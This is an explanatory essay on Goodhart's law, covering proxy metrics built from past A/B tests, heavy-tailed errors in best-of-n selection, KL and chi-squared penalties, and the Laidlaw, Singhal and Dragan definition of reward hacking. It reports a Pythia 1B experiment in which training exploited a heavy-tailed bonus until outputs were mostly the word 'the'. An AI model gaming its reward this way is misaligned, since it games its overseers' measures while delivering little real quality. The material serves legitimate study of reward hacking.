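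Suppose a company is choosing between clicks and repeat purchases as its proxy. The true effects on each proxy and on the north star metric have a variance of 1 across tests, and the sampling errors have a variance of 2. The figures for clicks follow the proportions in a simulation from *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023).

| | Clicks | Repeat purchases |
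|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true effects with the north star | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of sampling errors with the north star | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Covariance of true effects | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Covariance of sampling errors | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of estimated effects | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Correlation of estimated effects | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Clicks look about twice as good a proxy as repeat purchases but are actually about a third as good. This error also distorts the estimated gain from launch decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the gain from launching every change whose estimated effect on the proxy is positive. In this example, a company using clicks would appear to gain 0.37 standard deviations of the true north-star effects per test but would actually gain 0.05. With repeat purchases, it would appear to gain 0.18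 and would actually gain 0.14.

Adding users to each test helps, but running more tests of the same size doesn't, because each new test has the same kind of shared error. With ten times as many users per test, the sampling errors have a tenth of the variance, and the correlations become 0.28 for clicks and 0.52 for repeat purchases, which puts the two metrics in the right order.

Few companies can find ten times as many users, so analysts correct the estimates instead. They can estimate the covariance of the sampling errors precisely from a test with many users, because it depends on how the two metrics vary together among individual users. Subtracting 1.4 from the covariance for clicks and 2 from each variance recovers the true correlation of 0.2. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) develops an estimator of this kind, which Netflix uses to build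 proxies.

Another solution is to split the users in each test into two random halves, estimating the effect on the proxy in one half and on the north star in the other. Luck in one half is independent of luck in the other, so nothing needs subtracting. Chou and colleagues used a version of this to compare launch rules on 123 past Netflix tests, choosing the winner of each test with some users and measuring its north-star gain with the rest. A rule that used both the old and the new proxy looked far better than one that used only the new proxy when users weren't split, but about equal when they were. Both beat the old rule, and Netflix adopted the combined one, with an estimated improvement of 33%. The evidence for that figure was only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

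### Building a proxy from past experiments

Tripuraneni and colleagues went further and used the archive to design a proxy. They define its quality as the correlation between its *estimated* effect in a new test, which is what the company will see, and the *true* effect on the north star:

quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects).

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose one metric has a true correlation of 0.8 with the north star, but its noise variance is nine times the variance of its true effects. Another has a correlation of only 0.4, but its noise variance equals the variance of its true effects. The less relevant metric is slightly better, with a quality of 0.28 against 0.25. With ten times as many users, the more relevant metric is better, with a quality of 0.58 against 0.38.

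The method first fits a statistical model to the archive, treating each estimated effect as a true effect plus noise that is correlated between metrics. This separates the variation in true effects from the noise. The method then finds the weighted average of the available metrics that has the highest quality for a test of the planned size. Investors use the same calculation to get the most return for a given amount of risk, and here it similarly avoids putting a lot of weight on two metrics that move together.

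Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system, combining three expert-chosen metrics. They fitted the weights on some of the tests and evaluated them on the rest. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which a proxy moved significantly. The proxy score counts the tests in which the proxy and the north star metric both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracts those in which they moved in opposite directions, and divides the result by the number in which the north star moved significantly.

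| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weighted average | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Earlier weighting method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The improvement over the earlier method is modest. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a quality of 0.302 means that the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the true north-star effect about 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier method. A proxy this accurate can still be useful over hundreds of launches, particularly as its mistakes tend to be on changes with small effects, but it is weak evidence about any single launch. Tripuraneni and colleagues also acknowledge that the proxy score is flawed because it compares the proxy with noisy estimates of the north star,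 and the two share noise.

### When the correction makes the ranking worse

Removing shared noise gives a better estimate of each proxy's value, but it may not help a company choose between proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando and found that removing the noise often made the ranking of proxies worse.

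His explanation uses two candidates whose true covariances with the north star are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 and 0.4, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, and the better candidate leads by 0.8. A perfect correction for the noise reduces that lead to 0.2, but the random error from the limited number of experiments stays the same. The company would therefore need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two correctly as often as it would without the correction.

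In simulations that matched Zalando's archive, the uncorrected method ranked two candidates correctly 82% of the time. Methods that removed all the shared noise did so 64% to 73% of the time. Correcting only for the noise in the proxy was the most accurate, at 85%.

This happens when metrics that move with the north star among individual customers also tend to have the right effects in experiments. The example of clicks and repeat purchases is the opposite case. There the worse proxy has more shared noise, so the correction is essential. A company can tell which case it is in by splitting each experiment's customers in half, measuring how well each proxy agrees with the north star across the halves, and checking whether proxies with more shared noise agree better. At Zalando, the rank correlation between shared noise and agreement was 0.65.

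Zalando's north star was unusually hard to measure, though, because only about a tenth of the variation in its estimated effects was real. The correction can help when the north star is more reliable or there are many more experiments. However a company ranks its proxies, it should evaluate the resulting decisions on customers whose data wasn't used to make them. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the apparent reward of the uncorrected method rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

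### Changes that nobody has tried

Past interventions can only show how a metric behaved under the kinds of change that were tried. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in a new test come from the same distribution as those in past tests, and they warn that their method may do badly when conditions shift a lot. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) lists what has to stay similar when predictions are learned from earlier groups of users: the users and their early behaviour, the relation between early behaviour and the final outcome, and the treatments and their effects on the proxy.

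Suppose all of a company's past tests improved its recommendations, and visits rose along with retention. The company then tests sending everyone three extra notifications a day. Visits will probably rise, but the company can't tell from its past tests whether annoyed users will cancel later, and another thousand recommendation tests wouldn't help. Netflix's analysts chose their 123 tests because those tests resembled the future ones they planned to judge with the new proxy.

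A metric can also work better for a new intervention than its record with past ones suggests. Fleming and DeMets report that simvastatin, in a trial of patients with heart disease, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%, though the 50 cholesterol trials alone would have given little reason to expect much from another cholesterol drug. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result from heart-attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions.

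For a new kind of change, someone has to measure the goal directly at least once. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates in early trials to identify promising treatments, and clinical outcomes such as death in the large trials used to decide whether patients should get them. A company could similarly rely on the proxy for familiar changes, but run a longer test that measures the north star before launching an unfamiliar one.

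## Deciding how hard to select when the error has heavy tails

How strictly the editor can safely select depends largely on how common very large errors are, and a small example shows why.

Suppose half of the drafts are sound (G = 1) and half are unsound (G = 0). The error is independent of soundness, and the editor keeps every draft that scores at least m. A sound draft then needs an error of at least m − 1, and an unsound one needs an error of at least m. If T(x) is the chance that the error is at least x, the share of sound drafts among those kept is

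T(m − 1) / [T(m − 1) + T(m)].

The table compares three kinds of error. The Pareto error is heavy-tailed, with a minimum of 1 and T(x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The exponential error has T(x) = exp(−x) for positive x, and the normal error has mean zero and standard deviation one.

| Cut-off m | Sound, Pareto error | Sound, exponential error | Sound, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.759 |
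| 2 | 0.889 | 0.731 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.731 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.578 | 0.731 | over 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.508 | 0.731 | over 0.999 |

With the Pareto error, the best cut-off is 2, which keeps 56% of the drafts. At a cut-off of 100, only about one draft in a million passes, and it is hardly more likely to be sound than a draft picked at random. The correlation between score and soundness doesn't predict this, since it is higher with the Pareto error (0.50) than with the other two (0.45).

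The benefit of selection depends on the ratio T(m − 1)/T(m), which is how many times as likely a sound draft is to pass as an unsound one. With the Pareto error, the ratio is 1.37 at a cut-off of 10 and 1.03 at 100, so at high cut-offs soundness makes almost no difference to whether a draft passes. With the exponential error, the ratio is 2.72 at every cut-off. With the normal error, it is already 110 at a cut-off of 5 and grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

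### One extreme part or two moderate ones

The same thing happens when quality varies continuously. A very high score can come from a fairly good draft with a fairly large error, or from a draft where either the quality or the error is extreme and the other is ordinary. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a blog post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, explains the role of tails by comparing how likely these two cases are.

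If goal and error are both standard normal and add up to a score of 6, a split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a split of 6 and 0. If both instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−√|x|), the split of 6 and 0 is 2.8 times as likely as the even one. With the same heavy-tailed density and a score of 100, a split of 100 and 0 is 63 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. The exponential distribution is the boundary between the two cases, and under it every split into positive parts is equally likely.

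When one extreme part is the more likely explanation for a high score, the top scores come mostly from errors if the error has the heavier tail, and mostly from outstanding drafts if the goal does. In the second case, the metric becomes more trustworthy as selection gets stricter.

How hard to select in best-of-n depends on how fast the largest error grows with the number of draws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that if the error's tails shrink like exp(−x^θ), the largest of n errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 draws to 10,000 doubles log n, so the largest error grows by about 41% if θ is 2, as for a normal error, but quadruples if θ is ½. With power-law errors, such as the Pareto error above, the largest error grows faster still.

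### Where the goal peaks

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed several combinations of goal and error, assuming in every case that the two are independent. They keep the fraction α of options with the highest scores and let α shrink towards zero. A power law here means a tail that shrinks like x^(−a), where a smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail.

| Goal | Error | Correlation among those kept | Average goal |
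|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | exponential | reaches zero and stays there | levels off |
| normal | normal | falls slowly towards zero | keeps rising |
| uniform | power law | turns negative, then returns to zero | rises, then falls back to the baseline |
| power law | power law with a clearly lighter tail | approaches one | keeps rising |
| power law | power law with a much heavier tail | turns negative, then returns to zero | rises, then falls back to the baseline |

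In the normal case, the correlation among those kept shrinks roughly like 1/(ε√(2 log(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. With a uniform goal and a power-law error, the correlation is negative for small α and its magnitude shrinks like α^(1/a).

El-Mhamdi and Hoang based a rule of thumb on the case of a uniform goal with power-law error. If the metric has a correlation of ρ with the goal, they suggest keeping a top share of at least √(1/ρ² − 1). This is at least the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and at least the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

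The rule is a rough approximation for a bounded goal and a power-law error. It describes the correlation among the options kept, which can behave quite differently from their average quality. The table below assumes a uniform goal between 0 and 1, a Pareto error with a tail exponent of 3, and an overall correlation of 0.9.

| Share kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 49% | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.85 |
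| 12% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 |

The correlation among those kept reaches zero at about the top 25%, but the average goal keeps rising until about the top 12%. An editor who kept only the top 49% would miss much of the available gain, and would do better even by keeping just the top 1%. With an overall correlation of 0.99, the average goal peaks at about the top 4%.

Raising the cut-off removes the drafts that only just passed, so average quality rises whenever those drafts are worse than the average of the drafts above them. This can still be true when a few drafts with enormous scores and mediocre quality have brought the correlation between score and quality down to zero. Papers that define Goodhart's law by the correlation therefore report failure at a lower cut-off than papers that define it by the goal.

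If the goal also follows a power law, the decline may not start until selection is much stricter. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the tail exponents are 6 for the goal and 2.5 for the error, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's. The harm appears only when selection reaches about one in four million.

A slightly heavier tail in the error may not cause a decline. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is x^(−3) for the error and x^(−3.5) for the goal. Only about 1% of the options that score above 10,000 do so because their goal value is high. But each of these is worth at least 10,000, so the average goal value among all options above the cut-off is over 100, and it keeps growing as the cut-off rises. This happens whenever the two exponents differ by less than one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem gives a negative correlation for this case too, but it assumes that a constant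 in their formula is positive. The constant is negative here, so the correlation is positive.

### Theorems for whole classes of error

Kwa and colleagues proved results that cover many distributions at once. Their harmful case requires an error that is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. The goal must also have a tail that is lighter by more than a linear factor:

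t^p × P(G > t) / P(error > t) → 0 for some p greater than 1.

If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal G, and G has a finite mean, then E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G] as the threshold t on the metric M rises. Very strict selection therefore gives options whose average goal value is close to that of options picked at random.

The proof generalises the ratio from the first example. An option of quality g is T(t − g)/T(t) times as likely to reach the cut-off t as an option of quality 0. For a subexponential error, this ratio approaches 1 at every fixed g as t grows, so options of different ordinary qualities become almost equally likely to be selected. The remaining steps show that options of extraordinary quality are too rare to affect the average. A linear factor wouldn't be enough for this, because an option that passes the cut-off on quality alone adds at least t to the sum used to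 calculate the average.

The favourable case requires an error with T(t + 1)/T(t) → 0, where T(t) is the probability that the error exceeds t. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors don't, because their ratio is constant (0.37 when the mean is 1). If the goal is independent of an error that meets the condition and has no upper limit, the goal's average grows without limit as the cut-off rises, whatever the shape of the goal's tail. The theorem describes only the limit, so the average could fall over some range of cut-offs, unless the error is also log-concave.

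The harmful case also settles part of a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. Their numerical calculations for a uniform goal and a log-normal error showed the goal rising, falling and then rising again to a higher level, but they warned that these might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are subexponential, so even if the second rise is real, the goal must eventually fall back to its baseline.

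To see how soon the decline comes, Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. The goal had twice the standard deviation of the error, which implies a correlation of 0.89 between the metric and the goal. With normal errors, the goal rose throughout. They also tried six combinations in which the errors followed either a log-normal distribution or Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. In five of these, the goal peaked at between roughly 100 and 1,000 draws, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is too heavy for it to have a finite mean, the goal never rose noticeably.

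An editor choosing among ten drafts would have been safe in all but the Lévy case. Heavy-tailed error can remove all the benefit of selection, but *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical companion to the blog post, shows that keeping the top scorers is never worse on average than choosing at random if the error is independent of quality. If the cut-off score is m, then among drafts with a given error x, selection keeps those with quality of at least m − x. Removing the worst drafts can't lower the average, and since this is true for every x, it is true overall.

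### Huge scores at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score is heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can't guarantee what developers hope it will do, which is limit how much a model exploits errors in the score. For any target average score, however high, and any permitted divergence, however small, some distribution satisfies both.

To construct one, choose a very high score t and raise the total probability of options above t from T(t) to q. The average score rises by roughly qt or more, at a cost of about

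KL ≈ q log( q / T(t) ).

Raising the average score by c requires putting a probability of about c/t on scores above t, so the penalty is at most about (c/t) × log(1/T(t)). For a heavy-tailed score, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t increases.

Suppose we want to raise the average of the Pareto quantity from the first example by 10, when its standard deviation is only 0.87. Values above 10,000 average 15,000, so producing one every 1,500 draws is enough. This requires a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original distribution. Using values above a million instead requires only 0.0002 nats. The same increase would require 7.6 nats for the exponential distribution and 50 nats for the standard normal.

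The optimised model behaves like the original 1,499 times out of 1,500, so the goal's average value hardly changes unless the goal is heavy-tailed too. An accompanying blog post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty*, at first said it was "impossible" to recognise such a model from its outputs. The wording was changed to "difficult" after a reader objected that outputs scoring high enough to affect training would be easy to spot as outliers.

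The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would become large, so the goal might still improve. But they produced the failure in an experiment with a small open language model, Pythia 1B. They used one reward model's score as the goal and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training adjusted its KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. At first the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of "the". Later its outputs consisted largely of that word, and their scores exceeded a billion. The bonus was artificial, and clipping the scores would have prevented the problem.

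The penalty is more useful when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues state that if the goal and error are independent, both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average goal without limit. But the result needs tails lighter than any exponential. For example, suppose the goal is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1. Reweighting by exp(βM) raises the average goal to β and the average error to 1/(1 − β). As β approaches 1, the average error goes to infinity, but the average goal never exceeds 1.

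Capping or compressing the scores removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error if extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were capped. Compression also does nothing for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. If the editor in the first example replaced every score with its logarithm, the scores would be light-tailed, but the same drafts would win and the top one in a million would still be sound only 50.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the KL limit with one based on Rényi divergence, which restricts large increases in an option's probability more severely.

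### When the error depends on the goal

If bad options have more variable errors than good ones, selection can do worse than random choice, even when the errors are normal and average zero. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have a goal value of 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a goal value of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 1, 62% are correct. The share is exactly 50% for scores above 2, 25% above 3, and 0.5% above 5.

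*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) describes this as a competition between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect answers can dominate the highest scores despite a lower average score, provided their scores vary enough. This could easily happen with a reward model that scores sound reasoning accurately but nonsense unpredictably.

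El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that stricter selection can drive the average goal towards minus infinity, even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality. In their example, the error has a heavier tail for worse options. Checking only the error's mean and variance at each level of quality would not reveal the problem.

Measuring the best options more accurately can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the options' true quality is standard normal. The measurement error is normal with variance 4 if the quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The probability that an option reaches a high score m through quality alone shrinks like exp(−m²/2), while the probability that it does so through ordinary quality and a large error shrinks like exp(−m²/8). For large m the second case is far more common, so nearly all the top scorers have a quality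 of at most 1.

Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average goal at 0, but it is 1. Among the options between −1 and 1, one with quality g needs an error of m − g. Compared with an option of quality 0, its chance of reaching the score m changes by a factor of about

exp(−(m − g)²/8) / exp(−m²/8) = exp(mg/4 − g²/8).

As m grows, the term mg/4 gives more and more weight to the largest available g, which is 1. The average goal falls from 0.74 at a cut-off of 1 to 0.32 at 4, then rises slowly towards 1, reaching 0.57 at 10 and 0.96 at 100.

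The main point still holds after the correction, because the goal stops growing as the score rises. If every option had an error with variance 4, independent of the goal, each extra unit of score would bring another fifth of a unit of the goal without limit. But when the best options have no error, they can't be overrated, so mediocre options with lucky errors outscore them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case in which strict selection brings the goal down to its lowest possible value. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and low-quality options are more likely to have large errors. For an option of quality g,

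P(error > x | G = g) = exp(−g(y − 1)), where y = (x/η)^(b−1) and x is at least η.

Here η is the smallest possible error, and b sets how heavy the tail is. Averaging over all options gives P(error > x) = 1/y, a Pareto tail. Among the options with errors above x, the average goal is also exactly 1/y. The highest scores come almost entirely from large errors, so

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1),

which falls towards zero as m increases. With η = 1 and b = 4, the average goal is about one millionth for scores above 100, compared with 1 for a random option.

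Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, since a larger b makes the expression shrink faster. This is true when comparing equal scores, but not equal shares of options. Because the share of options with errors above x and their average goal are both 1/y, the 1% with the largest errors have an average goal of 0.01 whatever the value of b. For someone choosing how many options to keep, the goal falls because it depends on the error, and the weight of the tail makes almost no difference here.

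### Are real errors independent?

A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that independent noise is the wrong model for the failures people worry about. In those failures, the metric usually works in the situations that led someone to choose it, then stops working in different ones. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more imitation faces than people. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well might be helpless against one written to manipulate the reader.

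The post concedes much of this. It says complicated plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate, which would make both the goal and the error more variable for the same plans. In some fields good plans could be easier to evaluate, as with formal proofs that a computer can check. Kwa later called independence "pretty unrealistic" in a reply to a reader, but said the theorems need it and there is no obvious way to weaken it. He expects real errors to be heavy-tailed and related to the goal, in which case the result depends mostly on how good the options with extremely large errors are.

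Kwa and colleagues also use dependence between the error and the goal to explain a conflict between their theory and earlier experiments. Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall when they optimised against reward models. But the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, and light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal shouldn't cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors also have features that people dislike. They also mention that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than theirs.

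El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that recommends content and adjusts it in response to feedback, while the content gradually changes the user's taste. The metric predicts satisfaction but underestimates how easily taste changes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest metric value had a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed and were not independent noise.

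Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that under strong optimisation the harmful case is plausibly the default. They say that the conditions for better outcomes are narrow and that nobody can know in advance where the goal will start to fall. The theorems don't establish that the harmful case is the default, because they show what follows from particular tails and kinds of dependence, not how often these occur. Even if the peak is hard to predict from theory, it may still be possible to find by measuring the goal as selection gets stricter.

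### Estimating a tail

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot is a simple way to look at a tail. The editor sorts the errors and plots each against the value expected at the same rank in a reference distribution, such as the exponential. If the errors follow that distribution, the points lie on a straight line. If the points curve upwards at the right-hand end, the largest errors are larger than that distribution would produce. With an exponential reference, a curve that keeps getting steeper suggests a heavy tail.

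The Hill estimator gives a number for a power-law tail. It takes the k largest values, divides each by the next largest value after them, and averages the logarithms of these ratios:

H = (1/k) Σ log( X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎ ), for i from 1 to k.

Suppose the five largest errors are 30, 17, 14, 12 and 11, and the sixth is 10. The natural logarithms of the five errors' ratios to the sixth average 0.45, so the estimated tail exponent is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. With only five values, this estimate is very rough, and the standard error of the average logarithm is about 0.2.

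*Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses the estimator to adapt selection to each prompt, explains that a small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k includes ordinary values that don't follow the power law. Analysts therefore plot H for many values of k and look for a range where it is stable. The estimate also depends on where the scale starts, which is a problem for reward models because their zero point is often arbitrary. Adding 100 to all six errors changes the estimated exponent from 2.2 to about 17, although the differences between the errors stay the same.

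Kwa and colleagues used both methods on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did the Starling scores on the Llama texts, where the Hill estimate never stabilised. The Starling scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, which would mean a tail exponent of 5. But the estimate fluctuated elsewhere, and the authors judged the scores consistent with a light tail.

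Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average for Llama's texts, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A model that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points on average, with a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. Keeping only the best of every 630,000 or so outputs would raise the average far more for the same divergence. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a model could make huge gains with almost no divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out much higher scores elsewhere.

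These results are about scores, but a score can have light tails even when its error has heavy ones. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual, because the extremes of goal and error would have to cancel. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that it happens when the goal has a heavy lower tail. Suppose the reader scores every draft from 0 to 10, and a few drafts would expose the magazine to ruinous lawsuits. The error is the score minus the quality, so it is enormous for those drafts even though their scores are between 0 and 10. To find such errors, the editor has to measure quality as well as scores.

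Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, offer a more direct check for best-of-n. Let g(u) be the average goal of options at score quantile u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest scores to 1 for the highest. If no two options have the same score, the average goal of the winner is

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) g(u) du.

The average can fall as n grows only if g(u) starts to fall near the top. Someone who can measure g(u) there doesn't need to know the shape of the error's tail or whether the error is independent of the goal.

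For best-of-100, half the weight in this formula falls on the top 0.7% of scores. An editor planning to use best-of-100 should therefore have the usual reader skim several thousand drafts, then pay for careful readings of a few dozen from the top 1%. Fifty drafts chosen at random would probably include at most one from that range. For the same reason, we can learn a fair amount about best-of-100 from the 16,000 scores of Llama's texts, but almost nothing about selection as strict as one in a million.

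Gui and colleagues tested the approach on sets of model answers from several fields where a program can check the result. A measure of how g(u) behaves near the top of the score range, calculated on separate data, reliably predicted where limiting n would help. Failures at the top were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

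## Limiting the shift away from the cases where the metric was tested

An editor who knows only the correlation between score and quality across ordinary drafts can still get a guarantee about selecting for high scores. It makes no assumption about tails, and the error may depend on quality in any way. In return, the optimised distribution has to stay close to the base distribution, and KL divergence is the wrong way to measure closeness here. The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence,

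χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1,

where Q is the base distribution and P the optimised one. To calculate it, we average how many times likelier each option has become, over the options that the optimised process produces, and subtract one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An option that has become a thousand times likelier therefore enters the KL average as 7 and the chi-squared average as 1,000. Keeping the top quarter of options gives a chi-squared divergence of 3, and keeping the top 1% gives 99.

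The difference matters for the rare fabricated stories that score highly but have very low quality. The harmful reweighting with β = 1 is a smaller shift than best-of-4 by KL divergence but a much larger one by chi-squared divergence, at 5.5 compared with 1.3, because it makes fabricated stories 74 times more likely. The Pareto shift that raised an average by 10 has a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 440,000.

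### Where the guarantee comes from

Let m and g be a draft's score and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the base distribution. If their correlation is r, we can split quality into two parts:

g = r m + √(1 − r²) u.

Here u has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with the score. If optimisation raises the average of m by z, the average of g rises by r z plus √(1 − r²) times the change in the average of u.

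The editor knows nothing else about u, but its average can't move far unless the distribution does. With w = P/Q, the average of u after optimisation equals the average of w u under the base distribution. Since u averages zero and is uncorrelated with m, subtracting 1 + z m from w makes no difference, so we can use the average of (w − 1 − z m) u instead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares. These are 1 for u and √(χ² − z²) for the other factor. Therefore

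gain in g ≥ r z − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − z²).

The right-hand side is positive exactly when

z > √(1 − r²) √χ².

For any shift, some goal gains only this minimum, so a tighter bound requires knowing more than r. In the example of the fabricated stories, there are only three kinds of draft, so u has one possible form apart from its sign, and average quality follows the bound exactly. The guarantee ends at a β of about 0.8, where average quality is back at its starting level.

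The term √(χ² − z²) measures how much of the shift is not proportional to the score. It is zero for best-of-2 when scores are uniformly distributed between two limits, because w is then a linear function of the score. Quality then rises by exactly r standard deviations for every standard deviation the score rises.

### How many drafts a correlation can support

For best-of-n, if ties are negligible,

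χ² = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1),

which is roughly n/2 for large n. If scores are normally distributed, z grows much more slowly, so the guarantee must eventually fail. The table compares the guaranteed gain in quality with the gain when the error is normal and independent of a normal goal. All gains are in standard deviations.

| n | Score gain z | √χ² | r = 0.9, guaranteed | r = 0.9, independent normal error | r = 0.5, guaranteed | r = 0.5, independent normal error |
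|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 0.78 | 1.14 | −0.07 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 0.80 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.92 | 0.11 | 2.02 | −2.67 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −0.10 | 2.11 | −3.22 | 1.17 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the editor can be sure of an improvement with 50 drafts but not with 64. With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee holds for five drafts but not for six. Even a correlation of 0.99 guarantees an improvement only up to about a thousand drafts. The guaranteed gain is largest at eight drafts for a correlation of 0.9 and at two for 0.5, well before it disappears.

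A negative entry means that the correlation alone can't rule out harm. With independent normal error, the real gain keeps growing as n increases. The worst case for 64 drafts and a correlation of 0.9 requires quality to rise with the score up to about 1.6 standard deviations above average, then fall so far that the top 1.2% of drafts by score are worse than average. An editor can check for this by carefully reading a few dozen top-scoring drafts and, if it isn't happening, can choose from well over 50 drafts.

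Hard cut-offs reach the limit of the guarantee sooner. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee holds as long as the editor keeps at least the top 4%. Below a correlation of about 0.6, it covers no cut-off.

### Training with a chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses this kind of bound to train policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The paper calls a metric an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the goal over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. This excludes metrics that were poor from the start, such as the goal with its sign reversed, but allows a metric to be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less of the goal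 than the base policy does.

Their theorem splits the metric rather than the goal, and gives

gain in g ≥ (1/r) [z − √(1 − r²) √χ²].

This guaranteed gain is positive under the same condition as the bound above, but it is smaller. With eight drafts and a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.71 instead of 0.80. To account for this guarantee during training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the average metric minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the metric's standard deviation. The penalty is therefore heavier when the correlation is weaker.

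The chi-squared divergence here compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Chatbot developers usually penalise only changes in what the model does in a given situation. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the two are equivalent, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They can differ greatly when actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time chose actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalising actions alone, with any of the usual divergences, can't guarantee an improvement in general.

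They compared penalties in five settings:

- In traffic control, the metric is average speed and the goal is short commutes.
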